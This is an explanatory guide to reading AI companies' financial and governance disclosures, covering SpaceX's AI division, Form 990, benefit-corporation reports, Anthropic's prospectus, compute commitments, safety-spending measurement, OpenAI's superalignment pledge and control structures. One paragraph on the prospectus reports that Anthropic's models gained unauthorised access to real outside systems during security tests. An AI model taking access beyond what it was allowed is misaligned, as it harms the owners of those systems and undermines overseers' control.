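SpaceX reports AI as a separate division, but it includes several businesses. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* calls the prospectus the first audited public look at how the merger with xAI had changed the company, and gives the AI division's 2025 loss as $6.4 billion. The venture investor Tunguz explains that the division's $3.2 billion of revenue included advertising on the social network X as well as subscriptions and xAI's computing business. Even the subscription figure in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) combines X with Grok.

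By the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX had renamed the division "Super Intelligence", and the division's revenue had nearly tripled in three months to $7.56 billion. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, notes that the division includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, so the increase alone doesn't show that demand for Grok grew. Morningstar puts Anthropic's payments at $15 billion a year. Spread evenly, that would be $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the division's revenue, and would reflect demand for Claude rather than Grok.

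### Nonprofit tax returns

Most US nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, which covers their income, spending, mission, and the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury, but nobody has to audit it before filing, and the Internal Revenue Service examines few returns afterwards. With an extension, a nonprofit whose financial year ends in December can file as late as the following November.

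The return is most useful for comparing one year with another. *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, written by a scholar of nonprofit accountability and published by The Fletcher School, treats OpenAI's deletion of the word "safely" from its mission statement as significant and says the change went largely unreported. The money is harder to follow because a for-profit subsidiary appears mainly in a list of related organisations, with a few totals. Once OpenAI had moved its business into a for-profit company, the nonprofit's return covered only a small part of OpenAI's activity.

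### The documents OpenAI had offered to show

Form 990 also asks whether and how the organisation makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. The organisation must answer, even though it does not have to make the documents available. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), OpenAI had answered since its founding that any member of the public could review copies.

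WIRED asked OpenAI for the documents in December 2023. The governing documents were especially important then because they set out what the board could do, and the board had dismissed Altman the month before and then taken him back. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and gave WIRED only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations.

WIRED later found that two other nonprofits linked to Altman, OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, had made the same offer in their returns and also withheld documents. It is unclear whether anyone had taken up any of these offers in earlier years. If nobody had, the organizations could repeat the offer each year without having to show anyone the documents. Still, the offer could be tested because it specified the documents and the condition for seeing them. One request was enough to show that OpenAI would no longer honor it.

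OpenAI may have had a fair reason to withhold some papers, such as protecting commercial terms agreed with investors. That would justify blacking out passages or announcing the change in advance. It explains less well why OpenAI withheld its conflict-of-interest policy, which is usually a routine document.

The OpenAI Foundation must still file Form 990 and give a copy to anyone who asks. OpenAI describes its structure on its website, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California have published the terms it accepted when it restructured in 2025. But the for-profit business, where most of the money is, has not published its accounts. If OpenAI goes ahead with a listing, it must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts formal presentations to investors, so outsiders may have only a few weeks to read it before the shares go on sale.

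### The report a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders

The statement that a public benefit corporation must give its shareholders at least every two years has to contain four things, under Section 366 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*:

- the objectives that the board has set;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives;
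- an assessment of its success.

The board sets the objectives, picks the standards and judges the result, so the statement is a weaker test of the mission than it sounds. An AI company's board could choose "support safety research" as an objective, count published papers and accurately report success without mentioning that the company had released a model before finishing its tests.

By default, the company does not have to publish the statement, measure itself against an outside standard or have anyone certify the result. It can commit itself to any of these in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws, so a stronger duty would appear there. A company that has adopted such a duty has given up some freedom to stay quiet after a bad year.

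The Delaware provisions set no penalty for a missing or weak statement. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance the company's interests properly, but in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Members of the public cannot sue as beneficiaries of the mission, because the directors owe them no duty under these provisions. A misleading statement could still lead to a fraud claim if it affected investors' decisions.

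The statement is much easier to get after a company lists its shares, because anyone can then buy a share and become a shareholder. Employees who already own stock, and investors in private companies, can ask for the latest statement.

### Figures for investors, and leaks

Before it lists its shares, a company usually gives its best financial figures to prospective investors. No general rule sets what a private company must show them, and its slides may combine audited results with run-rate figures and forecasts. Large investors hire accountants to check the figures, but the public does not see what they find. In many private share sales, the company's only filing is a short notice called Form D, which gives the amount raised and very little else.

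The fraud rule still applies to these figures. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, which never listed its shares. But the rule mainly helps the investors who saw the false figures. A job candidate who hears the same numbers from a recruiter may have no practical way to check them.

Leaked figures come last because nobody is accountable for their accuracy. Even a genuine document can mislead, because the person who leaked it chose what to include. In the spring of 2026, for example, *xAI burned $6.4B last year* repeated a report that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and its first operating profit. The public had no audited accounts to check this forecast against. A reader should find out whether a leaked number is a result or a forecast, who prepared it and for whom, and whether a second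 outlet got it from a separate source.

Leaks have one advantage over filings in that they can contain information that no rule requires a company to publish, such as a dispute over whether a model was ready for release.

| Document | Obligation | Check | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Companies selling shares to the US public, at each sale | Auditor for the yearly accounts; banks; SEC staff | Harm to outsiders that would not affect investors |
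| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Listed US companies, yearly | Auditor for the accounts | AI units merged into larger divisions |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Listed US companies, three times a year | Auditor's limited review | Full risk warnings may be in earlier filings |
| UK company accounts | UK limited companies, yearly | Auditor, for larger companies | Dealings with the rest of the group |
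| Form 990 | Most US nonprofits, yearly | Nobody beforehand; tax authority examines a few | For-profit subsidiaries |
| Benefit statement | Delaware public benefit corporations, to shareholders at least every two years | Nobody, unless the company's own rules require it | Anything the board chose not to measure |
| Figures for private investors | Whatever the investors negotiate | Investors' own advisers | The accounting behind the headline numbers |
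| Leaks | None | The journalist, if there is one | Whatever the source left out |

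## Reading a company's accounts for its priorities

A company's mission statement can leave out money, but its accounts show who pays it, what it spends the money on and which future bills it is already committed to paying. Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest example from an AI company so far. The version of 26 October 2026 has audited accounts for 2023 to 2025 and unaudited ones for the first half of 2026. Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, and the first amendment added unaudited accounts for the third quarter.

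### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, above the $10.9 billion forecast leaked in the spring.

A company's sources of revenue show whom it has to please. Anthropic sells no advertising, so it has less reason than a social network to keep people looking at a screen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in nearly all the rest. Anthropic therefore earns more when businesses give Claude more work. Nolan (2026),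 in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, adds that about a quarter of revenue came from five customers and nearly half came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, a figure that bears directly on safety. On half-year revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The estimate gives outsiders an idea of what strict enforcement could cost the company, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic acted or how many violators it never found.

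The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before most financing costs, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Companies often also publish an "adjusted" figure that excludes costs they choose. Anthropic excludes shares given to staff as pay and its non-cash gifts to charity.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
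| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | about −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $974 million | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | 15% |

The adjusted figure helps readers compare one quarter with the next, but share-based pay is a real cost. It came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion.

In the first amendment, Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

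Without its charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion just before its share sale. A company that cared only about looking profitable would have avoided the charge, so taking it is some evidence that Anthropic has other aims. But donation matching also helps attract and keep staff, especially people motivated by the mission, and gifts to charity don't make Claude safer.

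### A loss that Anthropic did not spend

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. Yet its ordinary operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. The loss therefore does not mean that Anthropic spent $80 billion in a race to build AI.

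About $72.4 billion of the loss, or 90%, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 million on a note that converts into 10 million shares, and the shares then rise from $10 to $50. The lender can now exchange the note for shares worth $500 million. Under the accounting method Anthropic used, the company must raise the debt on its books from $100 million to $500 million and record a $400 million loss, although no cash has left the company. The debt comes off the books when the lender takes the shares.

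The earlier shareholders bear the cost, though the company itself pays nothing. If it had waited and sold shares at $50, it could have raised the same $100 million by issuing only 2 million shares, and the earlier shareholders would own a larger percentage of the company.

Under the rule, a company reports a bigger loss when investors think it is worth more, and would report a gain if its value collapsed. In the third quarter, revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. The operating result and cash flow are therefore much more useful than the net loss for working out Anthropic's priorities.

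### How much Anthropic has agreed to pay

Sceptics should be most interested in the money Anthropic has agreed to pay but has not yet paid. In the first half of 2026, it spent just $482 million on property and equipment, because it rents most of its computing power. The rental contracts run for years, and journalists who read the prospectus arrived at very different totals for them.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the filing's measures of Anthropic's commitments overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier. It had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. After June, it added about $245 billion of further minimum obligations.

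It is less clear what the $417 billion total covers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe it as future compute and infrastructure leases, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes it as computing deals that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. If Global Data Center Hub's figures are correct, that date can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to about $105 billion at most at the end of 2025. It is more likely a balance sheet date than a signing date.

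In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted seven large contracts, together worth $630 billion, and reported that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that. Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The October filing left the overall total blank. Anthropic filled it in a week later and raised it in the amendment of 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports.

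| Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments on 30 June |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June that had not started |
| $417 billion | Future leases (Hoffman and colleagues) or computing deals starting in 2026 and 2027 (Forlini) |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimate for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Seven large infrastructure contracts (Tully) |
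| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rounded figure for all computing commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November, including contracts signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

The last row is the one to quote, with its date, though the actual amount could be lower or higher. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was for arrangements that somebody could still end or that depended on unmet conditions. The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated contracts without a fixed price could cost.

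### The pressure to sell

The $900.9 billion in payments stretches to 2045, so comparing it with one quarter's revenue makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. Comparing one year's payments with one year's revenue is fairer. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level for a year, it would take in about $67.8 billion, slightly less than it owes, even before paying its staff.

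Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030. The bills grow after the first year, averaging about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its current annual pace of revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend. He thinks this will be easy if growth continues as before, but that the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to its limit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth fell from 144% to 47% that quarter.

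This matters for the mission because some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay even for computing power it doesn't use. If its tests found a serious problem in its best-selling model and it withdrew the model for a month, its revenue would fall, but it would still owe its contracted bills, which average about $5.9 billion a month. Shorter contracts would let the company cut some of its costs along with its sales, a difference the mission statement doesn't show.

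Anthropic is far from having to choose between safety and bankruptcy, though. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale brought in roughly $79 billion more. Together, these would pay its contracted bills for a little over two years even if it sold nothing. It can therefore afford a month's delay, and an employee or investor should ask why if it says otherwise.

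The contracts also have an ordinary business purpose. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has and that it has underestimated its needs before. Renting more at short notice proved expensive in the third quarter. The contracts also leave Anthropic free to choose how it uses the computers. If sales disappoint, it could turn capacity it has already paid for over to safety research at little extra cost, and whether it did so would reveal a good deal about its priorities.

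Some pressure comes from suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, resell its models and compete with it. SpaceX, another rival, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. A rival supplier might welcome a pause in Anthropic's releases, or object if the pause reduced sales it earns a share of. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to know which suppliers have any say in such a pause.

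### Why accounts have no line for safety

Investors can look up how much Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 ($8.9 billion), but not how much it spent on safety. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not the part spent on safety, and press coverage of the prospectus mentions no figure for safety spending.

Anthropic could publish one voluntarily, but it would first have to decide what counts as safety spending. The same computers train models, test them and serve customers. Many researchers work on both safety and performance in the same week, and their research often improves both. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training AI from human preferences, partly to make it follow people's intentions. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, so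 the cost of that work could be classed as either safety spending or product development.

Here is how far the answer can move, for an imaginary company that spends $10 billion a year on computing:

| Use of computing | Cost | Safety share if the company counts this and everything above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on keeping future AI under human control | $100 million | 1% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | $400 million | 5% |
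| Filters that block misuse by customers | $500 million | 10% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $1 billion | 20% |

All four shares are accurate. The company could announce that it had raised safety spending from 1% to 20% of its computing just by counting more of its existing work as safety. A rival that counted only the first row would look careless about safety by comparison.

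A useful disclosure would therefore include a definition, the total the percentage is based on, and the same calculation for earlier years. Publishing both a narrow and a broad figure would be better still, because readers could choose between them. Computing is probably the easiest cost to divide up, since companies keep records of which team runs which job. Staff time is harder to measure precisely, but companies already estimate it when they claim research tax credits.

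Even a perfect figure for safety spending would measure effort rather than results. A company might spend heavily on useless research, or prevent a disaster with a cheap test. The figure would also miss some of the most expensive safety decisions, such as delaying a launch or refusing a customer, because accounts don't report the revenue a company gives up. The estimate that 5% to 7% of revenue came from rule-breaking customers is unusual because it puts a rough price on one such decision.

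### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, about half a dozen people familiar with the matter told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

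The pledge left a lot open, though it sounds precise. Fortune's sources described disagreement over whether the team should get the same amount each year or most of it at the end. The words "to date" also limited the pledge to computing the company had already secured. Suppose a company has secured 1,000 units when it makes the promise, so it owes the team 200 units over four years, or 50 a year if split evenly. If the company uses 500 units in the first year and doubles that every year, the team's share falls from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth. The company would keep its promise while giving the team less than 3% of its computing over the whole period.

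In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company, rather than one team. But the original announcement had tied the computing power to aligning superintelligence. If tests and filters for existing products count too, 20% is much easier to reach, as in the imaginary company's table.

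Fortune's reporting makes it likely that the team got far less than it had expected. It's harder to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and OpenAI could in theory have left most of the computing until last. Disbanding the team after ten months makes that explanation hard to believe. Four pieces of information would have settled the matter:

- how much computing OpenAI had secured on the day of the announcement, and in what unit;
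- which projects counted towards the 20%;
- the minimum for each year;
- how much those projects had used so far.

OpenAI may have had good reason to keep the total from its rivals, but it could have let an auditor see it and publish only the percentage used. Full audited accounts would not have helped much, because they record what a company paid for its computers, not which team used them.

### What leaders stand to gain

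Leaders' financial interests are another clue to a company's priorities. A prospectus lists top executives' pay, the largest shareholders, and deals between the company and its insiders, and it must identify the shareholders who are selling. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows existing holders offering about 24 million of 825 million shares. When Anthropic enlarged the sale the next day, all the extra shares came from the company. Early investors and insiders were not rushing to sell, although many shareholders cannot sell until months after a listing.

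Salary is usually the least interesting of these figures, because a founder with a $10 billion stake gains $1 billion when the shares rise by 10%. A leader with little or no stake may still have a financial interest in the company's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit reported paying Altman about $76,000 for 2023, and he told a Senate committee that year that he held no shares in OpenAI. But he had invested in other companies that could benefit from its decisions, including the nuclear fusion company Helion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI was discussing buying electricity from Helion. Outsiders can learn less about the head of an AI unit inside a larger company, because the parent has to publish pay only for its own top executives.

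Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. The pledge is very large, but press reports describe it as voluntary and revocable, so it commits the founders to little until they start giving, although breaking it publicly would be embarrassing. The wording should also be more precise. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote of 80% of the founders' "wealth", which isn't quite the same as equity. A testable version would include a deadline and define which kinds of recipient count, since a founder could currently keep the pledge by giving shares to a foundation that he or she controls.

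If the founder with a $10 billion stake keeps the pledge, the remaining $2 billion is still more than almost anyone could spend, so an extra billion should matter less to them than to someone of ordinary means. That may make it easier to accept a falling share price for the sake of safety. But the founder still has a reason to want the price to rise, because any increase also adds to the $8 billion for charity. Someone who believes those donations will save lives might even feel a stronger duty to make the company grow. The pledge is therefore better evidence that the founders don't want to get as rich as possible than that they would slow down.

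Outsiders will be able to check some of it. Directors and senior executives of a listed US company must publicly report gifts of its shares to the SEC within two business days, so anyone can add up what Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have given away. The founders could make the promise much stronger by putting the shares in an irrevocable trust. They would keep control of the company, which rests on a separate share that carries votes but no money.

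### Two ways to read the safety passages

Anthropic's prospectus is strange reading for an investor. In it, the company describes a coming "age of miracles" and warns of "existential risks to society", and about 94 pages are risk warnings. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, highlights a warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

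One can read all this as an honest warning, because much of it is bad for business. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic said it was unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers might not keep up with such agents. These statements could put off customers such as banks. Anthropic also warned that its employees might lose morale or leave if they felt it was not living up to its values, a warning that critics could quote against it.

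One can also read the company's warnings about AI as a selling point. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, and a business that gives an AI system access to its files wants a supplier that worries about accidents. Talk of enormous danger also implies enormous power, which investors are paying for. Lawyers would insist on many of the warnings whatever the company believed.

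Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had a different complaint, that there was too little about danger. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine engineering, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also notes that Anthropic commits to letting evaluators work inside the company, but would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did too.

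His reading fits the audience, since business customers like to hear about reliability, but shareholders may be less pleased to hear that the company would give up their profits. In a document for shareholders, Anthropic could most convincingly show its commitment to safety by stating how much it was prepared to lose and under what condition. The warnings about insurance and legal liability are candid about risks to the company, but much less informative about what it would sacrifice to reduce risks to everyone else.

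The passage most worth following up is in the first amendment, where Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI has begun to greatly speed up AI research. An investor could take this as a boast, since Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. But crossing the threshold also has consequences under the written policy. When Anthropic announces that it has crossed it, outsiders can compare the precautions it takes with those in the policy, and check whether it has rewritten the policy in the meantime.

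## Checking who controls the company and who can change its promises

Anthropic's board can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it generally needs a shareholder vote to change the company's certificate of incorporation. Anyone relying on a promise should therefore find out who could cancel it. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Five questions cover most of that machinery at any company:

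1. Who elects the directors?
2. Who can remove them, and do they need a reason?
3. Who can amend the rules, and how many votes of which kind does that take?
4. Who can sue if the directors ignore the rules?
5. Can outsiders read the governing text itself, or only the company's summary of it?

The power to amend the company's rules deserves the most attention, because whoever holds it can also change who elects the directors. A listed US company must file its certificate of incorporation and bylaws with its prospectus, so those are easy to find. Surprises are more likely in the company's side agreements with particular shareholders, which may stay private. It helps to record the source document and its date for each answer, since companies often change their rules just before they list.

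### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic keeps voting power unusually separate from financial stakes. The table combines information from the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
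| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. The Class F share still gives them a majority of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority. A founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

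The founders vote as a group, and if a majority cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this majority is counted among the *continuing* founders, so the number needed falls as people leave. With three left, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founder control therefore has no fixed end date, and predicting when it will end requires knowing what makes a founder leave that company, such as resigning from Anthropic.

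Anthropic's trust is much more unusual than control by founders, which is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The trust can choose and dismiss most of the directors, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees objected to a planned release, they could advise the board against it or replace their directors, but they could not cancel the release themselves. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as having a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which gives it time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, makes the trust sound stronger by saying it can block important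 decisions.

The trust also has to use its power to elect directors. A pseudonymous analyst, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed the board's seven seats as they stood in early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to elect the other four directors, a majority, but had only three in place because it had not replaced Jay Kreps in the roughly five months since he resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie.

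### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. This makes the Class E shares more important than they look. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Popular AI says that in the filed version they vote on "specified protections". The share of Class E votes the founders need, which can be looked up in the certificate, matters because persuading half the staff is much easier than persuading nine-tenths.

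Employees' opinion of their leaders has no legal force at most companies, but here it could decide whether an independent body keeps its powers. Employees may be good judges, since they know the models better than the trustees do and many joined because of the mission. But many also own ordinary shares. If the trust's directors delayed a very profitable model, employees' votes would affect their own wealth as well as safety, and much of what they knew about the dispute would come from the founders.

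Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point. If the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's public-benefit provisions.

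Until then, insiders keep some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

### How outsiders learned the terms

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and called it an experiment. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it included a "failsafe" that let "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the percentages required.

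Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised the company, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required supermajority would grow over time. They also wrote that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but that Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

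In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman argued that, on the public evidence, the trust might be powerless. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to overrule the trustees, though the percentage required was unknown. Trustees who knew this might avoid a fight even if the investors never used that power. He did not think the trust should necessarily be all-powerful, because somebody may need to step in if trustees behave badly. But he objected to the secrecy, and because Anthropic could easily publish the percentage, he took its silence as a sign that the terms were weak. He suggested that if Anthropic would not release the trust agreement, an auditor could read it and publish an opinion.

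Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware. It set out the shareholder votes needed to change the trust's rights and also required approval from at least 75% of the board, which would protect the trust once it had elected most of the directors. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that one route for amending that older certificate required 85% of the voting power from November 2025. Stein-Perlman found the certificate mildly reassuring, but the trust agreement was still private and could contain other ways around the trustees.

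He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. Somebody told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. If so, one of the more alarming phrases in the public record was routine, and a reader with the full text could have found that out much sooner.

The uncertainty lasted until the share sale. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found nothing in the latest certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

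The prospectus disclosed several facts that outsiders had been guessing at for years, such as who holds the controlling votes and what ends the founders' majority. Readers should still check whether the filed exhibits include the trust agreement and the separate voting agreement, because a summary in a prospectus can leave out a clause that seemed unimportant when the lawyers wrote it.

### What only conduct can show

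A published rule can show that the trustees are allowed to remove a director, but not whether they would do it against the founders' wishes. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. This arrangement keeps the trustees and the company on good terms and makes it easier to replace a poor trustee, but it might also favour candidates the chief executive likes.

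The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Only one of those four, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was an original trustee. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original five trustees, left in 2024.

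Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's similar complaint about the trust's choice of directors, at least one of whom had no visible focus on existential risk. But the trust's main job is to choose and supervise directors, and Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of running an institution in a crisis. The weakness would matter if the board had to judge a technical dispute about whether a model was dangerous and most of its members depended on management to explain it.

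The best evidence of the trust's independence would be if it elected someone the founders opposed or removed someone they wanted to keep. Filling an empty seat promptly would be weaker evidence, but outsiders can always see whether it happens. Even a clear legal power can fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

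### OpenAI after its reorganisation

When OpenAI completed its reorganisation in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owned only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. But special voting rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the business and remove them at any time. On paper, the Foundation has more power over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's, because no other shareholder elects any of the directors.

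In practice, the Foundation's board supervised a business whose board had nearly the same members. When the new structure began, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the board of the business. Altman was on both. A director who had approved a launch for the business could hardly give the Foundation an independent view of it.

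The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the reorganisation, because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
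- The committee's chair, Kolter at the time, sits on the Foundation's board but not on that of the business, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two members of the Foundation's board, including that chair, must not be directors of the business.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The duty on safety goes further than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against other interests, because OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of some decisions. It is hard to decide which ones. A launch date is a commercial question, but also a safety question if testing is incomplete. If the board treated it as commercial, it could consider profit, and outsiders would probably never see the minutes.

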